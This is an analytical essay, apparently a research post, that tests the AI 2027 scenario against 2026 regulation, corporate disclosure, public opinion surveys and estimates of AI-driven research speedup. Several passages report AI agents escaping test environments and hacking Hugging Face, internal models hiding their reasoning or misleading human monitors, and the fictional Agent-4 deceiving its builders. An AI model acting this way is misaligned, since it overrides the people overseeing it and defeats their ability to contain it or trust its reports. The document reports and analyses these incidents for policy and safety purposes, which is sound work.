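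Both state laws require a large developer to publish how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also review its assessments before deciding to use a model extensively. Under both laws, the deadline for reporting an incident drops to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

If OpenBrain were in California and obeyed SB 53, the state should receive a summary covering Agent-2 by about April 2027, since the company starts using the model in January. That is before the public gets Agent-3-mini in July, but OpenBrain already has Agent-3 by April. The summary would be about catastrophic risk, so OpenBrain could truthfully report that it had assessed the danger of Agent-2 escaping and found it acceptable, without mentioning that the model had tripled the speed of its research. SB 53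 lets California share these reports with its legislature and the federal government, but the reports could still omit the speedup.

The European position is less clear. The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using a model to speed up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify. The code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply, calls for a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market.

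The two researchers' readings of these rules are in some tension. They argue that the code covers most internal models, citing a passage in the Act under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that goes into service. If they are right, companies would also seem to owe the detailed reports for those models, yet the researchers conclude that European regulators mostly receive just the general description. One of these readings is probably wrong, and what Europe can demand depends heavily on which one.

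A company could also avoid the question. The Act's rules on putting a system into service apply inside the EU, so a model that employees use only in San Francisco may not fall under them. The EU is behind in *AI 2027* for much the same reason.

### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper find three general problems in how these laws and the federal bill treat internal models.

The first is unclear scope. Neither state law defines "extensive" use, for example, so a company has some say in when its duties begin. This matters most in the first weeks, when only a small team has the model. OpenBrain could hardly claim that its use of Agent-2 isn't extensive, since the model does a large part of its research.

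The second problem is that the laws require checks at fixed moments, while a company can keep changing a model it uses internally. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it has nothing new to disclose until the next quarterly summary. The EU's code instead ties new assessments to changes in capability, though the company still decides whether a change is big enough to require one. This problem closely matches the scenario, in which OpenBrain keeps training Agent-2 while using it.

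The third problem is that regulators may not know an internal model exists, because it produces none of the complaints, news stories and independent tests that a public model does. Officials may have the power to demand details, but they have to know what to ask for and whom to ask. New York's register helps them identify the companies but not the models. The state laws also call for summaries rather than the underlying test results, and give officials no independent way to check the summaries.

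Of these, the lack of information is the most serious for the scenario. A court could settle what "extensively" means, and a legislature could require monthly reports, but any such rule would still depend on the company reporting honestly.

The main change since that analysis is in Europe. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers make it riskier to mislead the Commission, but they don't reveal which internal models exist. A company also has little to fear from losing market access for a model it isn't selling in Europe, though it may worry about its other products.

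The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarized on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, The Next Web reported in October. If the Commission goes ahead, the investigations would be the first real test of the law, and the Commission would have to take a position on how far it applies to a model inside the company that built it.

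The scenario is about right on Congress but too pessimistic about the states. By law, California and New York should learn something about a model like Agent-2 within a few months, though probably not the most important thing about it.

### What companies test before their own staff use a model

Even an honest company can report only what it has tested. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. Of the three companies that answered, one had finished the tests before deployment and one after. The third had finished only the tests for hacking, scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own) and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) beforehand.

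The companies' rules for internal use varied just as much. One had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another required the same risk management effort as for an external release. Two allowed only staff with a legitimate research need to use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. One of those two also logged everything employees typed and the models produced, and kept the logs for at least 30 days.

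OpenAI answered that models with "Critical" capabilities, the top level in its safety rules, would need extra safeguards during development whether or not it released them. It had no such models at the time.

The companies wrote these descriptions themselves and may have improved their practices since, as Anthropic did with its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. But if outside tests finish only after hundreds of employees have started using a model, no government can have the results when internal use begins, whatever the law requires. Officials would have to rely on the company's early impressions or test the model themselves.

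### Allies

Britain has had more access than it gets in the scenario, at least to models that were about to be released. Its AI Security Institute and the American counterpart jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before the models were released in late 2024. Anthropic also says two governments helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June 2026, so at least one government other than America's had access before the public did.

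This doesn't contradict *AI 2027*, where the British institute's agreement with OpenBrain covers only external deployment. Testers learn nothing about a model that the company never releases by testing a different one shortly before its release. Britain's access to internal models may also depend on the US government. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists as unknown whether the secret US framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

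The cryptography findings are a better test, because they came from unreleased models. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He called it new and valid and confirmed that it concerned algorithms currently in use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. But he would not identify the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

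Britain did learn something important about what unreleased American models could do. In the scenario, the British government is still uninformed in May 2027, and America's allies learn only from a leak in October that they have been given glimpses of obsolete models. But Britain learned of the cryptography findings from another government, which could have chosen not to tell it. Whitehouse did not say when the Americans told his agency, so Britain could have gone without knowing for anything from days to months.

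Britain is the ally with which the United States shares intelligence most readily, so its experience is a poor guide to what France or Germany would be told. The European Commission seems to have started asking about the escaped agents only after the companies had disclosed the incidents. The scenario's claim that allies see only what companies deploy externally is therefore too strong for Britain but may be nearly right for the EU.

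## What outsiders could learn about unreleased models, and what the public believed

Officials heard about some unreleased models privately in 2026, while everyone else had to rely on company publications, employees' statements and public incidents. In *AI 2027*, the public first hears of Agent-4 about a month after it is created, when a whistleblower leaks a memo. By then, most people have been underestimating AI progress for months. Testing this requires dates that show how soon people heard about a model and surveys that show whether they understood what AI could do.

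### How outsiders found out

| Source of the information | Example from 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental leak | Mythos Preview, 26 March | 30 days after internal use began |
| Company's testing report | Mythos Preview, 7 April | 42 days after internal use began |
| Company's risk report | Model 2, August | At least two weeks after the model existed |
| Published results | OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, 26 October | 8 days after the proof; unknown for the model |
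| Accident that affects outsiders | Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Unknown |
| Anonymous staff accounts | The best models at Anthropic and OpenAI, 24 November | Unknown |

The Mythos leak came from an unchanged software setting, not a whistleblower. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable. Its publishing software makes uploads public unless someone changes the setting. Two security researchers found the files, which included a draft post about a model called Claude Mythos. When Fortune told Anthropic about the leak on 26 March, the company closed off the files, blamed "human error" and confirmed that some early customers were testing the model.

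In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and said it was far better at hacking than any other model. It also said that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, and that defenders would get it first. Readers therefore knew much of the April announcement 12 days early, but they had to trust Anthropic's description of the model until the test results came out.

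Thirty days is very close to the month it takes for news of Agent-4 to get out, but that news comes from a whistleblower, without whom OpenBrain might have kept Agent-4 secret for much longer. Anthropic leaked a draft of an announcement it was already preparing. A company that never meant to announce a model would have no such draft to leak. Although the leak is good evidence that AI companies can be careless with secrets, it is weak evidence that a secret they were determined to keep would come out within a month.

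Anthropic was also deliberately showing unreleased work to some outsiders, including the early customers. The leaked files mentioned a retreat in the English countryside where the heads of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

The system card that Anthropic published on 7 April gave outsiders much more information. It includes results from several hacking tests, a comparison with the company's earlier rate of progress, outside testing, and a section on rare "reckless actions" by the model. According to *Overview*, a wiki page about the card, it was the first system card for a model that was not on general commercial release. A company can therefore close much of the knowledge gap without releasing the model, but it decides when to publish and what to leave out.

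Published results give outsiders a narrower view. The mathematical proofs and the cryptography findings showed that strong internal models existed, as did a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased version of Claude. Each result is evidence of one ability, but none shows how good the model is at AI research.

Accidents can expose an unreleased model if they affect someone outside the company. In July OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mills attributes the break-in to unreleased models. METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, published a detailed report in late August. But accidents are an unreliable source of information, because a company could keep quiet about one that stayed on its own servers.

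Employees gave the broadest but vaguest warning in 2026. Mills's sources said in November that the best internal models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a misleading version. In the replies Mills quotes, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied having much stronger models. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But the sources gave no measure of "far more powerful", so outsiders can't tell whether they meant a few months of ordinary progress or something much larger. Some of them also wanted companies to stop training new models, which gave them a reason to stress the danger.

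Releasing a model doesn't always settle whether a leak about it was accurate. In early September, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that may have made its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputed this, according to Axios. The company released the model that week, but customers could not see how it had been trained, so the release did not help them judge who was right.

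People with friends in the industry hear more. Shlegeris says the researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally volunteer what seem like important secrets. He also says companies keep some information from their own staff. He guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is probably more than halfway between that of an outside researcher like him and that of the chief executive.

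In AI 2027, information about the models before Agent-4 spreads much more slowly. In May 2027 news of them "percolates slowly" through the government and beyond, although Agent-2 has existed since January. Four months is well over twice the longest known delay for Mythos Preview. That seems too slow for a company that, like Anthropic in 2026, has customers testing its unreleased model. It is more plausible for a company that has limited the knowledge to 200 employees and has no launch to prepare.

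### The dismissals at OpenAI

When OpenBrain introduces security clearances in May 2027, it also sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety, because it fears they will become whistleblowers. In August the government wiretaps the remaining employees.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not say what information was involved. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

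The researchers dispute this. Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

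Neither side describes a leak to the public about an unreleased model, so the dispute is not a real-world equivalent of the Agent-4 memo. If OpenAI is right, it enforced the kind of rule that any company with valuable secrets needs. The researchers' account would mean that an employee can lose a job over what they tell an evaluator the company invited. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct without seeing the disputed information, which OpenAI considers sensitive.

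The firings may make other employees more cautious in either case. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. Mills still published accounts from more than two dozen anonymous sources less than seven weeks later, but does not say how many of them worked at OpenAI. If employees became more guarded with METR but kept talking to reporters, outsiders would hear many alarming claims and have less help checking them.

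### What people believed AI could do

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest to testing what the public knew about AI's abilities. From 29 September to 5 October 2025, the firm asked 2,000 US adults whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would gain it later or never would. It gave 24% of them a high score (12 or more correct answers), 61% a moderate score (8 to 11) and 15% a low score, so about three quarters of respondents got at least five answers wrong.

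Many respondents knew that AI could recommend films and translate. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown. The scores are only a rough guide because some of the answers are debatable. For example, the firm counted as correct the answer that AI cannot feel genuine emotions. But deception, one of the abilities the public knew least about, matters a great deal in *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 misleads the people who built it.

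In July 2026, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* asked 1,110 US adult citizens to compare AI with people. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were already on sale to the public.

| What respondents compared | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Thinking, compared with the average person | 33% | 29% |
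| Questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |

Only a third of Americans thought AI was better than people at complex reasoning. That looks low for models of this class, but "complex reasoning" could mean anything from a tax return to a mathematical proof. Some of the answers also clearly weren't about AI. Democrats were much more likely to say that AI thinks better than Republicans do than to say it thinks better than Democrats do, and Republicans did the reverse.

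Other doubts about AI may have been reasonable. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, a June 2026 survey of 1,126 adult citizens, asked workers whether AI could do other people's jobs as well. Fifty-six percent thought it definitely or probably could not, and 29% thought it could. The majority may well have been right, since Anthropic reported the same month that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

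In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of adults nationwide, a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. This is more direct evidence that people had underestimated the pace of progress, though they may have corrected their views since.

Some people misjudge AI because they have used only its weaker versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than OpenAI's best. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Users would naturally assume that an AI they can talk to is the smartest one. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who contrasts viral videos of voice mode failing at simple questions with OpenAI's paid coding model, Codex, which could spend an hour restructuring software. Karpathy thinks people's understanding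 of AI increasingly depends on which product they use and what they use it for.

In a representative US survey of 1,503 people in May 2025, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, according to *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). That was true, but it would also be true of a much better model, so someone who judges AI mainly by whether it makes mistakes could miss a great deal of progress.

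AI releases have surprised experts too. Shlegeris recalls that the ChatGPT moment in 2022 seemed to surprise everyone, including the people who had built it and people like him who had already talked to similar chatbots. DeepSeek's V3 model was also much better than most people, including employees of American AI companies, had expected. AI 2027 says most experts have underestimated AI progress over the past decade, though it describes the systematic evidence for this as limited.

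The evidence about what officials believed is weaker. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told Axios in September that Congress was struggling with how to regulate such a fast-moving technology. That doesn't show that legislators doubted AI progress, since they could believe in it and still not know what law to write.

### Access or disbelief

The scenario attributes the public's underestimation of AI to lack of access and disbelief, and the surveys give mixed evidence of disbelief. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reports more results from the Bryson Gillette survey, found that 49% of adults expected expert-level AI within two years. The survey's definition of expert-level AI included conducting original scientific research from start to finish without human guidance. About half the public therefore expected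 this kind of AI by autumn 2027, around when OpenBrain has it in the scenario. The same share expected superhuman AI within five years.

These answers may overstate what people believed. Respondents had just read that several large companies were working on such systems, which probably made the systems seem more likely, and they didn't have to act on their answers. They had also read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few accepted this. People seem to find very capable AI plausible, but not the sudden acceleration that *AI 2027* is about.

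People who use AI often seem to know only slightly more about it than others, which suggests that lack of access is not the main problem. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people with high, moderate and low scores used AI about equally often, although 29% of low scorers had never tried it, a higher share than average. In April 2026, YouGov found that 41% of daily users knew that "LLM" stands for large language model, compared with 34% of Americans overall, though someone can use a model expertly without knowing the abbreviation.

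YouGov's July poll provides some evidence on the other side. People who said they used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never did to rate it above humans at answering factual, complex reasoning and creative questions. This fits the view that trying a model changes more minds than reading about it. But people who already think highly of AI also have more reason to use it, and a higher opinion is not necessarily more accurate. A better test would give the best available model to a random group of people, have them use it for real work, and compare their beliefs with those of a similar group that only read about it.

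Someone who believes hands-on use changes minds could also object that the surveys count the wrong kind of use. A person who chats with an outdated voice model every day counts as a daily user, and so does a programmer who hands Codex an hour of work, but the programmer has far more reason to change their mind. This is a good objection, but it also suggests that earlier release would change fewer minds than the scenario's emphasis on access implies. Many people in 2026 weren't using the best models they could already buy, or weren't using them for anything difficult. If OpenBrain had released Agent-2 in January 2027, programmers and researchers would probably have noticed the improvement within days, but someone who only wanted recipes might not have noticed it at all.

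Using a model is also a poor way to learn about the abilities the public knew least about in the 2025 survey. A customer who uses a model for spreadsheets will rarely catch it deceiving anyone and will almost never see it try to avoid being shut down. People learn about these abilities mainly from published evaluations, which a company can release whether or not it sells the model.

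## How much of the scenario's speed depends on the gap

OpenBrain speeds up in *AI 2027* because its models do AI research, and it would have the same models if it also sold them. Withholding the models therefore adds little to its speed directly, but it could still have an indirect effect, because customers use computing power, rivals benefit from released models, and sales help pay for new data centers.

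The scenario's acceleration comes from a cycle:

1. OpenBrain trains a model and sets copies of it to work on research.
2. The copies help find better algorithms and produce training data, sooner than the human staff could alone.
3. OpenBrain uses both to train a better model.
4. The better model takes over the research, and the cycle starts again.

In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research without any involvement from customers, and this cycle is already running while OpenBrain sells its best model. In early 2026, Agent-1 gives the company an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in the same chapter. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 has raised the multiplier to 2. Agent-2, a better researcher, then raises it to 3.

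Withholding Agent-3 saves OpenBrain some work. In AI 2027, the safety team puts less emphasis on the usual defenses against misuse, since no customer will use the model for the foreseeable future. But staff time is no longer OpenBrain's main constraint by then. It runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Even this workforce speeds up research only fourfold, because research also depends on things that more coding can't provide.

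### What a three-month gap is worth

A multiplier of m speeds up only algorithms, which the scenario counts as about half of current AI progress. If computing power, the other half, keeps growing at its usual rate, then:

overall speed = (½ × m) + (½ × 1) = (m + 1) / 2

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it makes sense to add the two halves because capability depends on algorithms multiplied by computing power. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add.

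The table applies the formula to a company that always releases its models three months after it starts using them.

| Model and date in the scenario | Multiplier | Overall speed | Three-month gap, in months of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 | About 4 |
| Latest Agent-1, January 2027 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Agent-2, January 2027 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
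| Agent-3, June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 | About 16 |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 | About 76 |

Over a year and a half, this company's insiders go from about 4 months ahead of the public to about 16 months ahead, although the company hasn't become any more secretive. So a growing capability gap is poor evidence that a company has started to hold its models back.

The formula is a rough guide, and it is least reliable at high multipliers. It applies one multiplier to the whole gap, but in the scenario the multiplier rises from 4 to 10 between March and June 2027. Using an average of 7 would put the public 12 months behind in June instead of 16. The formula also assumes that progress comes equally from algorithms and computing power, which has been true recently but may not last.

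A bigger problem with the last row is that Agent-4 could run out of improvements to find. A multiplier measures how fast a company moves compared with researchers who have no AI, and both would eventually reach the same limits. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a multiplier of 100. If ordinary research would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after 5 to 10 years, AI would hit them in 18 to 37 days. So Agent-4 can make more than six years of normal progress in three months only if that much progress is left to make.

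### Computing power spent on customers

Releasing a model could slow OpenBrain down most directly by using its chips. In March 2027, three of its huge data centers are full of Agent-2 copies producing training data, and two more update the model's weights. Chips used to serve customers are unavailable for this work.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of an AI company that spends 64% of its computing power on research to make its models more capable and 19% on serving customers. The numbers illustrate a disclosure that Larsen and Dean want companies to make, so they may not match any real company, but they allow a rough estimate.

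Suppose that releasing Agent-2 doubled the share of computing power OpenBrain spent on customers, from 19% to 38%, and that all of the increase came out of research. Research's share would drop from 64% to 45%, a cut of 30%. In a simple model that Cotra uses, labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so a 30% cut to experiments alone would slow algorithmic progress by about 16%. If OpenBrain also had to run 30% fewer AI researchers, the slowdown would be 30%. Agent-2's effective multiplier would fall from 3 to between 2.1 and 2.5, and overall speed from 2 to between 1.6 and 1.8.

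That would slow OpenBrain down, but it would still be much faster than a company without AI help. It could also avoid most of the slowdown, because customers who switch from Agent-1 to Agent-2 free the chips that were running Agent-1, and OpenBrain can charge enough to keep demand down, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

A much larger shift of computing power toward customers would slow AI progress considerably. Larsen and Dean propose such a shift for that purpose. They roughly estimate that capping the share of computing power for capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the runaway version of the research cycle, by a year. But releasing a model doesn't give a company a reason to shift that much.

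### What rivals would gain

Release would also speed up OpenBrain's competitors, perhaps by about as much as stealing the model would. *AI 2027* estimates that China could do research nearly 50% faster if it stole Agent-1, which is about the speedup OpenBrain itself gets from the model. A rival that paid for access wouldn't get the weights, but it could still have the model write code and run experiments.

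Suppose OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself for six months with a multiplier of 3, while its rivals have only something like the latest Agent-1, with a multiplier of 2. OpenBrain makes 12 months of normal progress in that time and the rivals make 9, so withholding the model adds three months to OpenBrain's lead. If OpenBrain sold Agent-2 from the first day and the rivals used it equally well, they would also make 12 months of progress. OpenBrain would be no slower, but its lead would not grow and the field would move faster.

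The rivals probably wouldn't gain quite that much. Some would have too few chips to run many experiments, and OpenBrain could block requests for help with frontier research, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. But rivals can also train their own models on the output of a released one, which would help them too, though it takes longer than using the model directly.

### Revenue and data

Sales speed up OpenBrain's progress in the long run because they pay for chips. In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing, so revenue covers almost 90% of the cost. By withholding Agent-2, OpenBrain loses only the extra sales that model would have brought, since it still sells the Agent-1 family and adds Agent-3-mini in July.

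Revenue from releasing the models would arrive too late to change the scenario much. A company needs time to turn revenue into working data centers, and only eight months pass between Agent-2 and Agent-4. Investors might also lend against future products. If the takeoff lasted several years, lost revenue would be a much stronger reason to release the models.

Growth in computing power also accounts for a smaller share of overall speed as the multiplier rises. By the formula above, its share is a quarter when the multiplier is 3 and about 2% when it is 50. These shares understate the importance of chips, because both the AI researchers and their experiments run on them. A company that stopped buying chips would find it hard to reach a multiplier of 50.

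Customers may also provide data that a company can't produce internally. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) cites an argument that in most fields other than coding, the data needed for superintelligence will only come from using AI throughout the economy. OpenBrain avoids this problem by paying people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks and having its models produce the rest. If that doesn't work as well as the scenario assumes, a company that withheld its models would learn more slowly than one that sold them.

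Withholding Agent-2 instead of selling it might make OpenBrain 10% to 25% faster overall in 2027. The largest effect probably comes from freeing the chips that would otherwise serve customers. Withholding probably slows the field as a whole, because OpenBrain's rivals have to work with worse models.

### How much AI speeds up research in practice

This analysis assumes multipliers that were only forecasts in April 2025. The best evidence on actual multipliers comes from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly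 an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Writing code is also only part of the job. A comment on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa considers an engineer who spends half the day on other things, such as deciding what to build. If each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding can only double the engineer's output. Anthropic's increase is well above double, so either AI speeds up the other work too, or much of the new code is for tests and tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. (Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his own way of modeling this.)

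Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to labor, because experiments still need chips. In Cotra's simple model, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so even a true eightfold increase in labor would make it only about 2.8 times as fast.

The real gain in that quarter was probably far smaller. One forecast by the AI Futures Project assumes AI was making overall progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. The formula converts this to a multiplier of 1.4, which when squared gives about twice the labor. Eight times as much code may therefore have been worth about as much as doubling the research staff.

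By autumn the effect was much larger. In an 11-week investigation described in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may improve faster at these than at the rest of a researcher's work.

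In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's report to infer that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives this factor (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The table converts the estimates into the scenario's terms by solving the formula for m.

| Estimate of AI's effect | Overall speed | Implied multiplier |
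|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's assumption for May 2026 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| METR's figure with other companies' models, all credited to AI | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| METR's main figure, all credited to AI | 2 | 3 |

The scenario predicts a speedup of 1.5 times in early 2026 and 2 to 3 times in January 2027, so all of these figures are close to its predictions. Cotra also starts from METR's report and similarly estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.

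Lifland and colleagues say that 1.7 is five months ahead of the scenario, but the formula suggests a smaller lead. The implied multiplier of 2.4 falls between those of the latest Agent-1 and Agent-2, and OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027, only about two months after the group's November post. They presumably convert the scenario's multipliers into overall progress differently. Either way, the finding surprised them, because less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup this large by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

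The November estimate can also be consistent with their July estimate that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace. The July figure compared a range of measurable predictions with what had happened so far, while the November one is about how much AI is speeding up research now. If the acceleration is recent, a company can be ahead of the scenario on research speedup while still behind on the measurable predictions.

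Because of this evidence, everyone who wrote the update now expects an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. But the evidence comes from one company, and Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup.

Some support comes from Anthropic's staff, who informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra had estimated that the algorithmic speedup would require a factor of about 10, which is more than the square of the speedup, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The two figures are close, but people are bad at judging their own productivity, and Cotra describes the estimate of 10 as very uncertain.

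Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts like the one in *AI 2027* are much too aggressive. The tasks that *AI 2027* expected AI to complete 80% of the time are more than 100 times as long as the ones it completes that often at these companies. This is a serious problem for the scenario's picture of AIs working alone for very long periods, but less of one for the multiplier, since a model can speed up research a lot by doing many short tasks for people who check the results.

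The release gap affects who can see the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's internal models make that hard to believe, and recent ones raised the estimate of total acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Anthropic reached this speed while selling Fable 5 and other strong models, so a company can get a large speedup from AI without adopting OpenBrain's policy. But Anthropic's staff had better models than its customers for much of the year, and nobody knows how much faster or slower the company would have been if it had released every model immediately.

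### Slowing internal use instead of release

If a company's speed comes from using its models internally, delaying internal use should slow it down more than delaying release does. Anthropic began trying this in November 2026. Amodei announced two measures that affect the company's research cycle, along with a pause on general release, which does not. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

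Amodei also proposes a legal version of the wait, which would start at 60 to 90 days and apply to any frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. A qualified agency could lengthen it. He calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock used the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

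| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The first two columns give medians from very wide distributions, calculated as if companies kept up the wait throughout the takeoff. For the longer wait, Lifland also "generously" assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same family of models, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. In ronbodkin's version of the model, AI improves much more slowly at the kind of research judgment that is hardest to measure. This moves the automation of nearly all white-collar work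 from June 2027 to February 2029, a far bigger change than any of the waits would make.

A wait can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies to every new model, and each delay makes the next model late as well. But each wait costs less than its full length, since researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a takeoff that takes six more generations of Claude. If research stopped completely during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that. (Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short.)

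Under the scenario's own multipliers, a fixed wait would have little effect at first and much more once research is moving very fast, which is roughly what one would want from a limit on research speed. If the multiplier grows steadily from 3 in January to 4 in March 2027, a team whose model is 14 days old in March works with a multiplier of about 3.7 instead of 4, a difference it would hardly notice. Between June and September, the multiplier rises from 10 to 50. The same 14-day wait would then reduce it from 50 to about 39, and a 60-day wait would reduce it to about 17.

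Lifland reports that the six-week delay in pretraining, though it sounds like the stronger measure, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even so, at most about 7% of the six weeks would turn into a real delay.

The main reason is that Anthropic's staff can keep using their current models to look for better algorithms during the delay, and can improve those models with further post-training. When the new run starts in January, it can use whatever they have found since November, so it should produce a better model than a run that began on time. annawang (2026) calls this an "algorithmic overhang" in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* and gives it as a reason to delay using new models instead of delaying their training.

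The comparison puts the training delay at a slight disadvantage because the delay happens once, while the estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it applies to every model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights, so slowing dangerous capabilities wasn't the delay's main purpose. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That can be true even if Lifland is right, since a company can lose much of its lead in a six-week delay without changing very much when dangerous AI arrives.

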